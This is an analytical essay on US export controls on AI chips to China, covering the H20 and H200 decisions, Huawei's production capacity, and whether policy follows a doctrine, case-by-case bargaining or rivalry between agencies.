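The H200's commonly cited speed is 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a total processing performance of 15,832. The MI325X's speed is 1,307.4 trillion, which gives 20,918. The table also includes the H20 and the B200, a leading Blackwell chip, for comparison, based on commonly cited figures.

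| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

Officials very likely set the TPP limit by taking the faster of the two chips they wanted to allow, AMD's MI325X, and rounding up. The limit is only 82 points above the MI325X's TPP, whereas the H200 falls about a quarter below both limits.

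There could still be a principle behind the choice of products. The line separates Nvidia's Hopper generation, and AMD's comparable chips, from Blackwell. Excluding the current generation is a reasonable rule, close to the old practice of staying a couple of generations ahead. But it depends only on American products, while a rule based on foreign availability would depend on what Huawei can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions neither Huawei nor any other Chinese chipmaker in the document.

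The limit is also fixed. According to the rule's summary, a chip qualifies only if American customers could already buy it when BIS published the rule. A chip that Nvidia releases in 2027 would not qualify even if it were slower than the H200. BIS could amend the rule, but the rule does not commit the agency to doing so when Chinese chips improve.

The cap on quantity, at half of American shipments, also fits poorly with a policy of dependence, because a seller who wants to keep a customer dependent would not normally let the supply run out. BIS counts shipments from the chip's first commercial delivery in the United States to the date of the application, so the cap is cumulative, not annual. As American buyers move on to newer chips, China's allowance stops growing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put that allowance at about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

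The exporter also has to certify several things:

- The sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from American users.
- The buyer and its remote users are not military or intelligence bodies, and do not work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The buyer screens its customers and has described its physical security.
- A cloud provider that buys the chips will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

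Most of these conditions make the exports safer, and any doctrine could include them. The supply certificate has more to do with industrial policy. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, disputes the worry behind it in *Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argues that Nvidia cannot simply turn H200 capacity over to Vera Rubin, its newest line, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. He concludes that the government should not use export controls to steer what Nvidia makes. His capacity argument is good for Vera Rubin but weaker for Blackwell, which TSMC makes on the same family of processes as the H200, so a trade-off between H200 and Blackwell production is at least possible.

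The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", and that American users do not lose foundry capacity. This aim is much weaker than Sullivan's, since any American lead would satisfy it. It is compatible with the dependence doctrine, but the rule doesn't mention dependence or the government's hope of keeping Chinese developers on American software.

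### How Beijing responded

The dependence doctrine works only if Chinese companies buy the chips and Beijing lets them. Rhodium Group warned in July 2025 that the policy assumed a passive Chinese government. Beijing had many ways to interfere, including energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred H20 installations. In September 2025, according to ITIF, Beijing banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products, so American officials had a clear warning before Trump approved the H200.

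In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology firms to halt their orders, according to Howell. Washington kept licensing buyers and had approved about ten by July, including Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that month that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

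Beijing then relaxed its position a little. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, which Beijing also granted case by case. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that these were to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

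By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to people who spoke to Reuters for AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

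These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. It can't have sold many of them earlier, because Kessler had called shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong trivial in mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted much of the stock as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The sales figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's own accounts.

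Beijing also chose which uses to allow. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that officials told companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). This is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick wanted. China would use American chips for the work that its own chips do worst, and Huawei would keep a large and growing market to itself.

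Beijing may have been holding out for a better chip. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Michael Horowitz suggested in December 2025 that China might refuse the H200 and demand Blackwell. If that was the plan, it had not worked by November 2026, when the United States still barred Blackwell. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, offers the simpler explanation that Beijing prefers to build demand for its own chip industry. The preference for Chinese chips in inference supports that explanation.

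Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Supporters of sales are right that the demand exists. But an order does not guarantee delivery, and Nvidia did not need the H200 decision to win the RTX Pro orders.

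### How many chips Huawei can make

The case for selling is strong if Huawei can supply the whole Chinese market, because American limits would then achieve little. Otherwise, each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

Rhodium Group reports that American officials privately expected Huawei to produce about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while others projected 700,000 or more. Much of the difference comes from processor dies that Huawei could not legally order from TSMC and instead obtained through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. The higher projections include these dies, so they overstate what Chinese factories can make. Huawei cannot repeat the trick now that it is public.

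The Center for a New American Security averaged several estimates for 2026 and arrived at about 390,000 H200-equivalents. If that is right, the full American allowance of 900,000 would have more than tripled the chips available to China from these two sources. In a similar calculation, Chris McGuire, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Nvidia might export 3 million H200s in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically. He was writing before BIS published its cap, under which Nvidia could export 3 million only after shipping 6 million to American customers.

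ITIF thinks that comparing single chips overlooks Huawei's strategy of connecting many weaker chips into very large systems called supernodes. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72. This helps make up for slower chips, but it takes more than five times as many, and Huawei is short of chips. In September 2026 the company announced that its next supernode would connect 4,096 chips instead of the planned 15,488, which experts attribute to shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not meet demand even within China.

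Huawei is nevertheless gaining market share. *Глава Huawei* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports Xu's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of that market. But market share is a poor measure of whether China has enough chips. With Nvidia almost shut out, Huawei could hold 90 percent of the market and still leave most demand unmet.

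The evidence on output therefore favours the critics of H200 sales. Supporters can fairly reply that Huawei is improving, and that a limit which works in 2026 may fail by 2029.

### Whether dependence could work

The dispute between ITIF and the critics at the Council on Foreign Relations depends largely on whether China needs these chips. ITIF wrote that China did not need them. It put China's share of the world's data-centre capacity at about a quarter, against 44 percent for the United States, said that China had computing power to spare, and argued that electricity was the real bottleneck. McGuire replied, in effect, that chips were the one part of AI in which China was clearly behind, and that both Premier Li Qiang and the head of the AI developer DeepSeek had complained of the shortage. The tripled server prices suggest that McGuire was right. ITIF's claim also weakens its own case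 for selling the H200, since China would not become very dependent on a chip it did not need.

ITIF's objection to the 25 percent charge is more convincing. A government that wants Nvidia to win customers from Huawei should not make Nvidia's chips more expensive. ITIF would rather have American negotiators press Beijing to open its market. That would at least address what stopped the sales, though it would also make the doctrine another subject for bargaining.

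It is also unclear how the United States would use China's dependence. If it plans to threaten to cut off chip sales in a crisis, China has good reason to prepare, especially since Washington has already cut off the H20 once. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Beijing buys American chips to learn from them while it builds its own. If the plan is only for Nvidia to keep its customers, the United States gains revenue and influence over software standards, but little leverage over Beijing.

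Dependence on software may last longer than dependence on any one chip, although Huawei is trying to reduce that too. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It has reportedly been building a translator that would let programs written for CUDA run on Ascend. It took the same approach with its phones, keeping them compatible with Android until its own operating system was ready.

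There is some evidence that American restrictions change what Chinese developers do. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied public language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per China-associated project and by 0.012 per American project. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. These findings support the claim that restrictions encourage self-reliance. However, the study covers models and software, so it cannot show that selling chips again would reverse the change, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it would not.

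American policy has not followed the dependence doctrine consistently either. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia still use CUDA, and Washington could end their access far more easily than it could recover chips from Shanghai. A policy of keeping China dependent should therefore favour renting over selling. Yet the November 2026 rule on remote access applies once a data centre provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold equals about 758 H200s, whereas the same government had licensed individual Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000.

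The revenue at stake is also evidence that officials did not mainly want Chinese demand to pay for American research, because they restricted the larger source of revenue and kept the smaller one. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to Technopolis News. Licensed H200 sales, at the rate of their best quarter, would bring in less than $10 billion.

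Other parts of the policy do fit the doctrine. Rhodium Group pointed out that the doctrine makes sense only if Washington keeps its controls on chipmaking machines, because those controls slow Huawei while Nvidia competes with it. The November rule tightened the conditions for foundries to make advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. The government has also kept Blackwell off the Chinese market throughout. Someone who believed in keeping China dependent would choose this combination of selling older chips while withholding the newest ones and the means of making them.

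Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, may soon provide a better test of whether the US government holds this doctrine. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version forward by three quarters and now plans to release it in early 2027. Outside analysts expected the 960 to come close to the H200. If it does, and Huawei can make enough of them, the H200 will lose much of its appeal, and a government that wanted to keep China dependent would have to offer it something faster, the next step up being Blackwell.

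## The view that controls are bargained case by case

The two doctrines disagree about which chips China should have, but under both, the answer depends on what the chips would let China do. On the bargaining view, American officials mostly care about what they can get for lifting a control. The control has to hurt, and the President has to be willing to remove it, but its threshold doesn't need to be carefully derived.

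Some people who think the Trump administration bargains over controls case by case consider the practice dangerous. Others are officials who took part in the bargaining and defend it. The two groups agree on more of the history than opponents usually do.

### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, from American exports for seven years. ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran, settled the case, and then broken the settlement by paying bonuses to executives involved in the Iranian sales. It could not make its products without American parts, so it stopped its major operations.

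On 13 May 2018 Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business (Trump, 2018). "Too many jobs in China lost", he wrote, adding that the Commerce Department had its instructions. The next day he said that ZTE bought many parts from American companies and that his decision also reflected "the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A week later he told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into ZTE and that he was doing it "as a favor", according to a White House transcript. Kevin Wolf, who had launched the case as a Commerce official under President Obama, said the reversal left him "speechless" (Fortune, 2018).

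The June settlement required ZTE to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow for ten years, replace two boards of directors and its senior managers, and accept compliance staff chosen by the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) describes these penalties as the harshest ever in such a case. But *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE* (Detrick, 2018) reports that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, called the settlement a "personal favor" to Xi, meant to create goodwill before Trump's summit with North Korea. The Senate adopted a measure to block the deal within hours of the announcement, but Commerce lifted the ban in July, once ZTE had paid.

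The administration had a reasonable defence of the ZTE deal. According to FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*, it argued that heavy fines and new management, combined with "keeping the ability to put them out of business", would deter other companies. The ban was also a punishment for misconduct, not a limit on China's technology, and enforcement agencies often settle cases. But they don't usually do so because a foreign head of state asked, so the decision to negotiate looks like bargaining even though the terms resemble ordinary enforcement.

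What Beijing gave in return is unclear. Fortune noted that Chinese regulators had restarted a stalled review of the American chip designer Qualcomm's bid for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, but could not tell whether this was related to ZTE. China had still not approved the bid when Qualcomm abandoned it that July. If there was a trade, the United States seems to have received mostly goodwill.

Huawei was a more serious case because officials had described it as a threat to American security. In May 2019, about a week after BIS put the company on the Entity List, Trump called it "very dangerous" and immediately added that he could imagine including it in a trade deal. Asked what that would look like, he said it "would look very good for us", according to a White House transcript. His trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, had been trying to keep trade and security separate in the talks, according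 to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump says Huawei could ‘possibly be included’ in deal*.

In late June Trump met Xi in Osaka. Trump (2019), in *Tweets of June 29, 2019*, wrote that he would let Huawei buy American products "at the request of our High Tech companies and President Xi", as long as the sales did not affect national security. In the same tweets he said that he would not raise tariffs during the talks and that China would buy large amounts of American farm produce. Marco Rubio, then a senator and later Trump's Secretary of State, replied that bargaining away the restrictions would be "a catastrophic mistake", because nobody would take American warnings about Huawei seriously again (reproduced in Converge Digest).

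Huawei is also the best early evidence against the bargaining view. Trump later said he would discuss the company in the second phase of the trade talks, according to another White House transcript. But in May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs, and the restrictions were much tighter when Trump left office than when he first offered to trade them. Perhaps Beijing never offered enough, or perhaps officials who cared more about security won the argument. Either way, Trump's willingness to discuss a control did not mean he would trade it away.

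### The H20, banned and released

The H20 went through the whole cycle in about four months. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the official reason was the risk that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

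This was a sensible technical criterion. The earlier limits were based on processing speed, while the H20's strength is moving data quickly, which makes it very good at running trained models. According to Rhodium Group, the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had led some observers to conclude that the controls should cover chips like this. The letter was consistent with the denial doctrine.

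But the letter went out on the day the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. Shortly before, China had put export controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other products. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement would last for the "indefinite future". It did not follow the letter with a published rule, so the requirement was easy to relax.

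Nvidia forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, almost as much as its $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter.

Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had given it "assurances" that it would receive licences to sell its H20 chip in China. The Wire China, a business magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls, reported that Huang had found a way to bypass the agencies and appeal directly to the President. When Trump defended the decision to allow the sales in August, he called the H20 "obsolete" and "an old chip". Two analysts told the magazine that his words sounded like what Nvidia had been saying in private.

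One Trump administration official gave The Wire China a different account. The official said the H20 had needed no licence under Biden and now did, so the administration had "controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled". That's true, but a licence requirement restricts very little once the government has promised to grant the licences. Biden's officials also say they would have banned the chip eventually.

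### The price

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308, a comparable chip. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent but Huang had negotiated him down. He wanted the money "because I'm giving you a release", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) takes its title from his description of the agreement.

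The sum was small for a government. If H20 sales had returned to $4.6 billion a quarter, the 15 percent share would have been $690 million a quarter, or a little under $3 billion a year. The order of events also suggests that money was not the main reason for the reversal, since Nvidia got its assurances in July and agreed to pay in August. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, thinks the fee was added to a decision that came out of the trade talks with China (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). If Wang is right, there were two bargains, one with Beijing over trade and a later one with Nvidia over money.

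The government was also oddly casual about collecting its share of Nvidia's revenue. Some of the company's Chinese customers had licences from July, but it reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter (Fortune, 2025). At the end of August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. In the meantime, Nvidia could have shipped some chips without paying the government anything. The company warned investors that a demand for a share of its revenue might lead to litigation (Fortune, 2025).

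Analysts who spoke to Gordon in August thought the deal was a one-off. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected pushback from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy to discourage any further weakening of the controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government now had "the model and the beta test" and asked why it should not expand the arrangement. Trump's press secretary also suggested it might apply to other companies, according to The National (2025).

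Bessent turned out to be right. In December Trump approved the far more powerful H200 and asked for a larger share. He said the government would receive a quarter of the chips' value, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). An official worried about a chip's power would restrict a stronger chip more tightly. The administration did attach a quantity cap and other conditions to the H200, but it also raised the government's share, which makes more sense for a seller with a more valuable product.

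### What the magnets had to do with it

Bessent and Lutnick both took part in the negotiations between the United States and China. In June 2025, immediately after the negotiators met in London, Bessent told the Senate that "there would be no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". But in July Lutnick told a reporter that "we put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets".

Bessent then contradicted himself. In July he described the H20 control as "a negotiating chip that we used" in London and at earlier talks in Geneva, "all part of a mosaic", according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). This statement is harder to reconcile with his testimony than Lutnick's is. Lutnick might have been describing an exchange that the governments agreed after Bessent testified, but Bessent placed the bargaining in May and June.

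He may have meant in June that there was no one-for-one swap, only a general relaxation on both sides. Or officials may have made up the bargaining story in July, because a trade with Beijing was easier to defend than a favour to Nvidia. Rhodium Group points out that July was the first time anyone in the administration claimed that the H20 ban had been a bargaining chip all along. The administration's claim is weak because it conflicts with what the government told Nvidia in April, and the people making it had an obvious motive. There is much better support for the more modest claim that officials were using the ban in negotiations by the early summer, since two cabinet members who were there both said so.

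Outsiders still don't know the terms. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator, wrote to Lutnick that summer to ask what the administration had sought from China in return for relaxing the controls, and what it had obtained. She concluded that the administration had no clear strategy (Shaheen, 2025).

If there was a trade, it mostly restored what both countries had at the start of the year, when China could buy H20s and American manufacturers could buy magnets. On this account, the United States gave up little that it had held for long, but it showed Beijing that withholding rare earths worked.

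### Controls to keep and controls to trade

Chip companies use specialised software to lay out and check designs with billions of transistors, and a few American firms dominate the market. Gordon reports that by late May 2025 the United States had restricted exports of this software to China, along with aircraft parts and some chemicals. Lutnick explained on television in June that China had been "slow-rolling" the delivery of magnets after the Geneva talks, so "we put on our countermeasures", according to CNN. He added that Trump had allowed his negotiators to back off to get a deal done. The United States lifted the software controls in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales.

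This is the clearest case of bargaining in the record. The controls began because of a dispute over magnets and ended when China made concessions on them. In this explanation, Lutnick made no claim about what Chinese engineers might design with the software. The Wire China reports that the administration drafted the controls without the staff of BIS, the agency that would have assessed such a claim.

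Rhodium Group suspects a further exchange, in which Beijing approved an acquisition in return for American restraint on chip-design software. China's competition regulator cleared Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of that software, to buy Ansys, an engineering software firm, the day before the H20 reversal. Rhodium's evidence is mainly the deal's timing and sensitivity, so this is only a reasonable guess.

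Rhodium Group uses cases like these to divide American controls into two kinds. Foundational controls are meant to last, because they slow the development of China's own chip industry. The main example is the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Transactional controls, like those on design software, exist to be traded. The distinction is helpful because a government may bargain freely over some controls while following a doctrine on others. At the end of August 2025, less than three weeks after the 15 percent deal, the administration tightened the rules on sending equipment to foreign-owned chip factories in China.

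The H20 fits neither category well. The government justified restricting it by citing Chinese computing power, which suggests a foundational control. But it imposed the restriction privately on the day of a tariff increase, never wrote a rule, and relented three months later. Rhodium Group noted that officials could still publish a rule and then grant more or fewer licences depending on how talks with Beijing were going. The chip would then be under a permanent control that officials administered transactionally.

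A bigger problem is that the categories are easiest to apply in hindsight. In July 2025 Rhodium Group listed a planned rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies as one of the measures that fit a policy of containing China, yet BIS suspended the rule that November as part of the trade truce. The officials who drafted it may well have meant it to last. Whether a control is foundational depends on whether the President is willing to trade it, and he may not know that until he is offered something in return.

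Trump's remarks about Nvidia's Blackwell chips illustrate this. In August 2025 he called the chip "super-duper advanced" and said he wouldn't make a deal with it, but then said he might if Nvidia "enhanced it in a negative way", and suggested cutting its performance by 30 to 50 percent. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told The Wire China that even at half performance the B300, a Blackwell chip, would beat the H100 and far exceed the 2023 limits. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". Trump has not approved one, so the limit has held so far, but he has already discussed ways around it.

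The administration also bargained over chips with friendly countries. The diffusion rule would have put the United Arab Emirates in its capped middle tier, along with most of the world. Commerce promised a simpler replacement when it dropped the rule in May 2025, but none had appeared by April 2026, according to Esposito and Sergi. Instead, the administration began negotiating with governments separately. It reached an agreement with the Emirates on AI infrastructure, with an annex that was supposed to contain cybersecurity requirements and terms to keep Chinese suppliers out. As of July 2025, it had not released the details. The agreement was bargained, but keeping Huawei out of Gulf data centres would serve either doctrine, and Rhodium Group counts requirements of this kind as arguably foundational. Separate negotiations are less predictable for other governments. Under the tiers, a government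 could see from the rule how many chips it could import, whereas now it has to ask Washington for its terms.

### Credibility and leverage

Critics of the H20 deal in both parties worried about what other governments would conclude from it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said it signalled that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, did not want a precedent that gave the government an incentive to license sales. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, thought that basing decisions about what companies could sell on "political whim" was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

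The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines, and in 2022 it tried to persuade them by acting first. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called the American controls a "down payment" that showed the country had "skin in the game". If Nvidia can return to the Chinese market by paying a fee, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can reasonably ask their governments why they should keep giving up sales. China has also long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage. American officials have always denied this, but Matt Axelrod, a former head of enforcement at BIS, argues that they can no longer do so very convincingly.

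But this argument assumes that the allies joined because they trusted American motives. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, agrees that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI. He also says that Japan's government decided it could accept the lost profits but not "conflict with the United States". If the allies joined largely because they feared Washington, putting a price on the H20 may weaken their support less than the critics expect, though it would make that support more grudging and more dependent on continued American pressure.

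The argument that bargaining invites pressure from Beijing seems stronger. Biden's officials had long treated technology controls as off limits in talks with China. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports, American manufacturers ran short, and Washington relaxed controls on chips and software. Rhodium Group concluded that Beijing "may as well try to press for further concessions". China supplies about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and can slow export licences again.

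Defenders of bargaining can cite the same facts. The rare-earth cut-off threatened carmakers and defence firms, and new mines and processing plants outside China will take years, so the United States needed something to offer in the meantime. A control that can never be lifted may still keep chips out of China, but it gives Beijing no reason to release rare-earth magnets. Trading chips for magnets would also be a good deal if the chips mattered little, and Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

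Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan who has since left the government, makes an argument that supports these defenders. He calls the idea that chip controls are about stopping the Chinese military "a nice lie" that people in Washington tell themselves. He argues that the military will get the computing it needs with or without the H20, so the controls are really about economic competition. If Ball is right, exchanging chips for minerals swaps one economic advantage for another, which isn't especially shocking.

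This defence works only if the United States loses little by giving up the H20 and China values the chip enough to offer something in return. Both can be true, since a Chinese hospital could gain a lot from better AI without Americans losing anything. But officials who justify controls by the size of the American lead have to count China's gain as their own loss, so for them a concession that pleases Beijing harms the United States almost by definition. China's later ban on buying Nvidia products also suggests that Beijing did not value the H20 much as a concession, however badly Chinese companies wanted it.

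Reversals have another drawback, which matters most to supporters of the dependence doctrine. Esposito and Sergi argue that each one makes the United States look like a less reliable supplier and speeds up China's efforts to do without it. Washington's leverage will therefore shrink as it is used. Beijing's leverage over magnets will shrink in the same way, so a truce is a good bargain for whichever country makes better use of the time.

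The government can also offer to lift a control without trading it for an unrelated concession, by saying what conduct would end it. It partly did this with ZTE, which had to pay a penalty, change its management and accept outside monitors. This gives the company a reason to comply and doesn't reward Beijing for withholding something unrelated. It is much harder to do with AI chips, because under the denial doctrine the problem is China's capability, and China couldn't get the chips back by changing any particular conduct. An official who wants leverage from those controls has to trade them for something else, such as magnets, which gives China a reason to withhold magnets the next time.

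## The view that rival agencies and interests set the controls

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to chips. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate security policy. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) BIS normally writes export rules itself, and agencies don't usually disclaim a rule on the day they issue it.

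A third view holds that chip rules result from competing pressure by departments and companies that want different things and each influence part of the process. Unlike the doctrine and bargaining views, it holds that no one in Washington decides what the controls are for. If that is right, it may be pointless to ask what the United States meant by a particular limit, because the limit may be a compromise that no official would have chosen alone.

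### Three ways to explain a decision

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave this argument its standard form in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He analyzed the Cuban missile crisis using three models of how governments decide, and identified different causes with each.

An analyst using the unified-actor model treats a government as one person and explains a decision by looking for the goal that would make it sensible. This works fairly well for the January 2026 rule on the H200. One person who wanted Chinese revenue and a continued American lead might well have settled on selling older chips in limited quantities, with a laboratory check. But an analyst who can assume two goals and weigh them freely can make almost any rule look sensible. The model also fits poorly with the government's decision the following November to make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent chips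 that it was willing to sell them.

In the routine model, large organisations work by standard procedures, so leaders get what those procedures produce. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the same pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise the sites in photographs. Making the sites recognisable did not require a decision in Moscow.

Something similar seems to have happened with Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, but this did not change the regulations, and BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule had absorbed some of BIS's earlier guidance, so for about eighteen months exporters could not be sure how much of that guidance survived. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)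 reports that Chinese firms may have used the confusion to buy Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The officials were probably right about the law, since BIS's guidance of May 2026 treated the old requirement as still in force, but an exporter could have read the rules differently. It is hard to think of an official who would have wanted this result, and the routine model can explain it without assuming that anyone did.

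The internal-politics model treats a decision as the outcome of a contest among officials, each with a job to protect, beliefs of their own and some means of getting their way. Allison called such outcomes "resultants", a term from physics for the combined effect of several forces, which can move an object in a direction none of them was pushing. He also popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' positions on an issue depend on the jobs they hold. In this model, American officials can strike deals with one another whether or not anyone is also bargaining with Beijing. The best example from the chip controls is the dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company.

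### Control hawks and the case for running faster

In *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), the political scientist Hugo Meijer describes a contest between two coalitions that ran through decades of American policy on China. The "control hawks" wanted tight restrictions on military-related technology. The "run faster" coalition thought that such restrictions were becoming less effective as other countries learned to make the same goods, and that the United States would do better to let its companies sell abroad and stay ahead by innovating. Meijer's account draws on 199 interviews he conducted, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables.

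Support for "run faster" extended beyond business. Meijer found that a growing number of people in Washington no longer saw a trade-off between exports and security, and supported looser controls for the sake of American military strength. Lutnick's case for selling the H20 comes from this argument. Sullivan's 2022 speech was a clear win for the hawks.

This history supports the division view in one respect. If both camps have been in Washington all along, a change of policy may mean only that the other camp now has the President's attention, not that there is a new doctrine. Meijer's account also suggests why the hawks did so well in 2022. He thought the United States had lost much of its ability to keep technology from China, but advanced AI chips are an exception because so few companies can make them.

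### The camps in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the present camps comes from a few days of reporting in November 2026. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, drew on six unnamed people who had heard or received accounts of the discussions. On their account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Four others pressed for it:

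- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth
- Jamieson Greer, the U.S. Trade Representative
- Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and national security adviser

The positions of Defense and State fit Allison's saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, but the Treasury's fits it badly. Bessent negotiates with China, so he had more to lose than most from annoying Beijing, yet it was Lutnick who warned of a trade war. Rubio's record also explains his view better than his office does, since as a senator he had opposed trading away the restrictions on Huawei.

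Bessent is not a hawk in Meijer's sense either. In 2025 he had called the H20 control a negotiating chip. A few days after the November rule, he said that the United States needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips for China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His quarrel with Lutnick therefore seems to have been much more about chips reaching China illegally than about how many it could buy legally. Someone who wants to keep China dependent on older American chips also has good reason to stop the newest ones from being smuggled in.

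The role of the White House's AI office is less clear. David Sacks argued for chip sales when he was Trump's AI adviser. Caputo and Curi name no AI official at the meetings in November, when Trump phoned Elon Musk for a technical opinion instead.

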